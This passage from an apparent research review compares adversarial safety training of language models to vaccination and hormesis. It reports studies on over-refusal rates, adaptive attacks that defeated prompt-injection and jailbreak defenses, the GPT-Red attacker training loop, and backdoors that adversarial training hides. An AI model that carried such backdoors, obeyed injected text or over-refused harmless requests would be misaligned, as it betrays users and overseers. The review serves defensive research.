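Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain over-refusal by what else a harmful request contains. A request for help with a fake testimonial video includes harmless phrases such as "create a video", and training ties those phrases to refusal as well. To test this, they stripped the harmful intent from their training requests and checked whether models refused what remained. Their training objective mixes two losses, much as Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images:

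L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

Here α acts as the dose. A version of Llama-3-8B with its safety training undone refused 3.6% of the harmless remainders before training, 71.4% after training at α = 0.2, and 100% at α = 1. When Xue and colleagues reworded the remainders so that they resembled the originals much less, the refusal rate at α = 0.2 fell to 45.4%, as their explanation predicts.

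The choice of harmless examples matters more than their number. The model refused 95.8% of grade-school math problems when the harmless data was about 22,000 general instructions, but only 1.0% when it was 248 examples built from the harmless remainders. On one test set, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time before any training, 8.0% after training with the 248 examples, and 1.4% after training with the general instructions.

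On the first claim, these results look like a trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. But they cover only two doses, too few to rule out a benefit at a lower dose.

The size of the trade-off varies between models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't contradict the before-and-after experiments, but it suggests that a developer can't infer from frequent refusals that a model is hard to attack.

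### Flaws that training hides

A lower attack success rate doesn't prove that training has removed a flaw. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor, a harmful behavior triggered by a particular cue, and found that adversarial training could hide or strengthen it. Sheshadri and colleagues later removed backdoors more effectively, without knowing the cue, by attacking the model's internal activity during training instead of its input text. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a partial replication that did not test adversarial training, found that a backdoor's survival depends on the model and on how researchers planted it. There, one kind of training seemed to remove the backdoor, but the harmful behavior returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

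## Training on fixed attacks compared with training against a learning attacker

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may score well on similar attacks only because it has learned that collection. Adaptive attacks are a harder test because the attacker designs or optimizes them against the particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks, which got past all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

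### Defenses trained on prepared attacks

Three of the twelve defenses rely on training a language model on attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers that the model's developer has trained it to refuse. StruQ and Meta SecAlign target prompt injection, which is untrusted text written to make a model act against its user's or developer's instructions. The text might be in an email or web page that the model reads while doing a task.

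Nasr and colleagues attacked all three defenses with programs in which a language model proposes attacks, the program scores each one by how well it worked, and the scores guide the next proposals. They used reinforcement learning against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which also updated the attacking model's weights. Against Meta SecAlign, they used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly altered earlier attacks.

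On a benchmark for models that use tools, only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The success rate against Circuit Breakers was 100%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. If training on attacks resembles either vaccination or hormesis, the training these three models received looks like vaccination.

The attackers had ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defense at all, not how much effort it would take, so a defense that fails their test may still make attacks slower or require more computing power. The test is also stricter than the worm experiments, in which nobody searched for a heat shock that would defeat the pre-warmed worms. A model could have gained some general toughness, as the second claim requires, and still lose to an attacker with enough time.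 Nasr and colleagues doubt that these models gained much, and conclude that the training gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers.

They see the same pattern as in image classifiers, where only methods that optimize the attack during training, such as projected gradient descent, gave real robustness.

But optimizing attacks during training may not be enough. Data Sentinel, another of the twelve defenses, is a prompt-injection detector trained with a min-max objective like the one for image classifiers. The adaptive attacker still got past it and switched the protected model to a different task, which the model performed about as accurately as a model with no defense. Perhaps the attacks used in training were too weak or too similar.

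### How GPT-Red and its defenders learn

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They gave it roughly as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI gives its production models. The attacker and its defenders repeat these steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender model to carry it out.
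2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack.
4. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering text that a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
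5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models.

Without a reward for finishing the task, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to do anything.

In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the attacker trained against the Gopher chatbot kept asking about invisibility. Wallace and colleagues therefore added defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. To check the effect, they trained an attacker against nine defenders whose weights were frozen, and replayed the attacks that had beaten each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always work,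 which suggests the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

This setup comes closer to the third claim than image-classifier training does, because GPT-Red's defenders produce their own responses and learn from whether those responses earn a reward. Engineers still write the tasks and checks and define success.

### Learning attackers compared with frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker's learning matters by training defenders from the GPT-5 series against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen language model instructed to write attacks. The second was also frozen but could try its attacks on the defender and refine them. The third learned alongside the defender. On held-out tests of direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, the defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and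 ended up the most robust.

That defender's robustness rose almost steadily throughout training, even though the attacks became harder and more complex. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a tactic and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Because the dose rose along with the defender's tolerance, an overdose is hard to observe. We can't infer from the rising robustness what would happen to a defender that met the hardest attacks at the start.

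### Attacker strength as a dose

A smaller experiment at Microsoft comes closer to varying the dose. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model against learning attackers of two sizes. Both attackers had been trained to attack beforehand, and the defenders were also rewarded for answering harmless requests helpfully.

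The table gives results in percent. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains disguised requests, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks unlike those in training. The last two columns show how many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones the model answered, from WildJailbreak and from another test, XSTest.

| Attacker in training | HarmBench attacks succeeding | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | DAN attacks succeeding | WildJailbreak look-alikes answered | XSTest look-alikes answered |
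|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender that answered fewer harmless requests. This is the same trade-off as in training on fixed red-team data, and no single outcome rises and then falls. The two-point drop on XSTest may be noise, since repeated runs of a similar setup varied by about that much. The ten-point drop on WildJailbreak's look-alikes is less likely to be noise. General-knowledge scores barely changed, from 73.5% before training to 73.3% after training with the larger attacker.

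Training against very weak attacks brought no special benefit. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's practice, HarmBench attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 4.9% with the full method. Their explanation is that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so the defender wins too easily and learns less.

Protection against DAN was the weakest result, and doubling the attacker's size hardly improved it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the attackers' reliance on a few ways of framing their requests may explain the weak protection. Two published remedies for this narrowing did not restore the attacks' variety. The researchers suggest training the attacker against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

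They also compare their defenders with Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. A model that finds its own weaknesses fits the third claim better than one that faces a separate opponent. But Self-RedTeam's gains were smaller. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.8% to 16.8% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak. The systems also use different training algorithms, so this doesn't prove that attacking oneself works less well.

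### Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6. Engineers then mixed those attacks into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside ordinary tasks. The attacker therefore seems not to have kept adjusting to GPT-5.6 as GPT-5.6 trained. In that respect, GPT-5.6 resembles the three defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, although its attacks came from a far stronger and more varied source.

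One test of GPT-5.6 is the closest thing to a hormesis experiment in the work on language models. Wallace and colleagues took a set of GPT-Red's attacks and measured how often each succeeded against a defender model over several trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and the whole field of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89% across everything held out. They don't report a separate figure for the stronger half.

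GPT-5.6's protection therefore extended beyond its training dose, as the pre-warmed worms' protection did and the MNIST network's did not. But both halves of the set came from the same attacker, so the stronger attacks may be better versions of the weaker ones, in which case the test shows protection against greater severity, not against a different stressor. The coding test is better evidence of broad protection because GPT-5.6 had not encountered prompt injections in that setting, though the attacks were still prompt injections.

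The test also lacks the comparisons needed to detect hormesis. Nobody trained a second copy of GPT-5.6 on the stronger half, or varied the number of attacks while keeping everything else the same. So we don't know whether training on mild attacks helps more than training on severe ones, or whether some dose would have done harm.

In a separate red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red could try out attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios that neither model had trained on, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for an earlier public competition. This second result is limited evidence of robustness, because replaying old attacks is a fixed test, and Meta SecAlign had also looked safe on that kind of test.

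The largest improvement was on a hard class of direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. Resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class, and a specialized attacker from the same project supplied the test cases. Five of the six benchmarks in that comparison came from GPT-Red, so a high score may partly reflect the model's familiarity with GPT-Red's style.

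The two models also differ in many ways besides GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on known prompt injections in text from connected apps, and most of the gain came early, from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's accounts conflict on whether GPT-Red's forerunners contributed to that jump. The paper dates their use in training from GPT-5.2, and the announcement from GPT-5.3.

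It would be another trade-off if the model became more robust by refusing more requests. Wallace and colleagues included over-refusal in their test plan, and OpenAI reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. Neither document gives figures. A large loss would probably have been noticed, but a loss of a few points, like those in the Microsoft experiment, could easily have been missed.

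### Jailbreaks and later models

GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on ordinary prompt injection. Jailbreaks therefore give a rough test of cross-protection. If training on prompt injections made a model tougher in general, GPT-5.6 should be harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports that the two performed about equally well against multi-turn jailbreaks. Although OpenAI considers that evaluation unfinished, the result looks more like vaccination than hormesis.

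GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better on both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes its resistance to jailbreaks to improved robustness training. The model withstood jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that were quite different from those it trained against. So training against some jailbreaks does seem to protect against others, even if training against prompt injections didn't protect against jailbreaks. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests, which suggests that a model can become more robust without refusing more of them.

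In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party, such as a website. Robustness to these attacks from GPT-Red rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, found a smaller improvement using 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

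The two tests count failures differently. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to a fall from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt. This is a clear improvement, but at about 3.5-fold it is much smaller than eighteenfold. Astra had continued to train with the GPT-Red method, so some of the gain on OpenAI's own test is probably specific to that attacker.

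Not every later model matches Astra. OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 family, is barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

### New attackers against a finished defender

Results from the board game Go are a reason to be cautious about all these scores. Tseng and colleagues (2024) trained Go programs over repeated rounds against attackers that learned to beat them. The programs learned to withstand those attackers but still lost to new ones trained against the finished programs. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on a known type, so the training had not fully protected the programs against even one kind of stressor.

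Go should be easier to defend than a language model's open-ended work, because the rules are fixed and the programs play far better than any human. But a Go attacker can steer an entire game, while GPT-Red usually controls a single piece of text, so the failure in Go may not fully apply to language models.

The more important difference is that the Go attackers were tested on the same program they had trained against, whereas GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and tested on GPT-5.6, although it could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting them. Its success rate of below 4% therefore measures how well GPT-5.6 resists a strong attacker trained against its predecessors. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do considerably better, and OpenAI reports that further training of this kind has continued to find new attacks that break its existing models.
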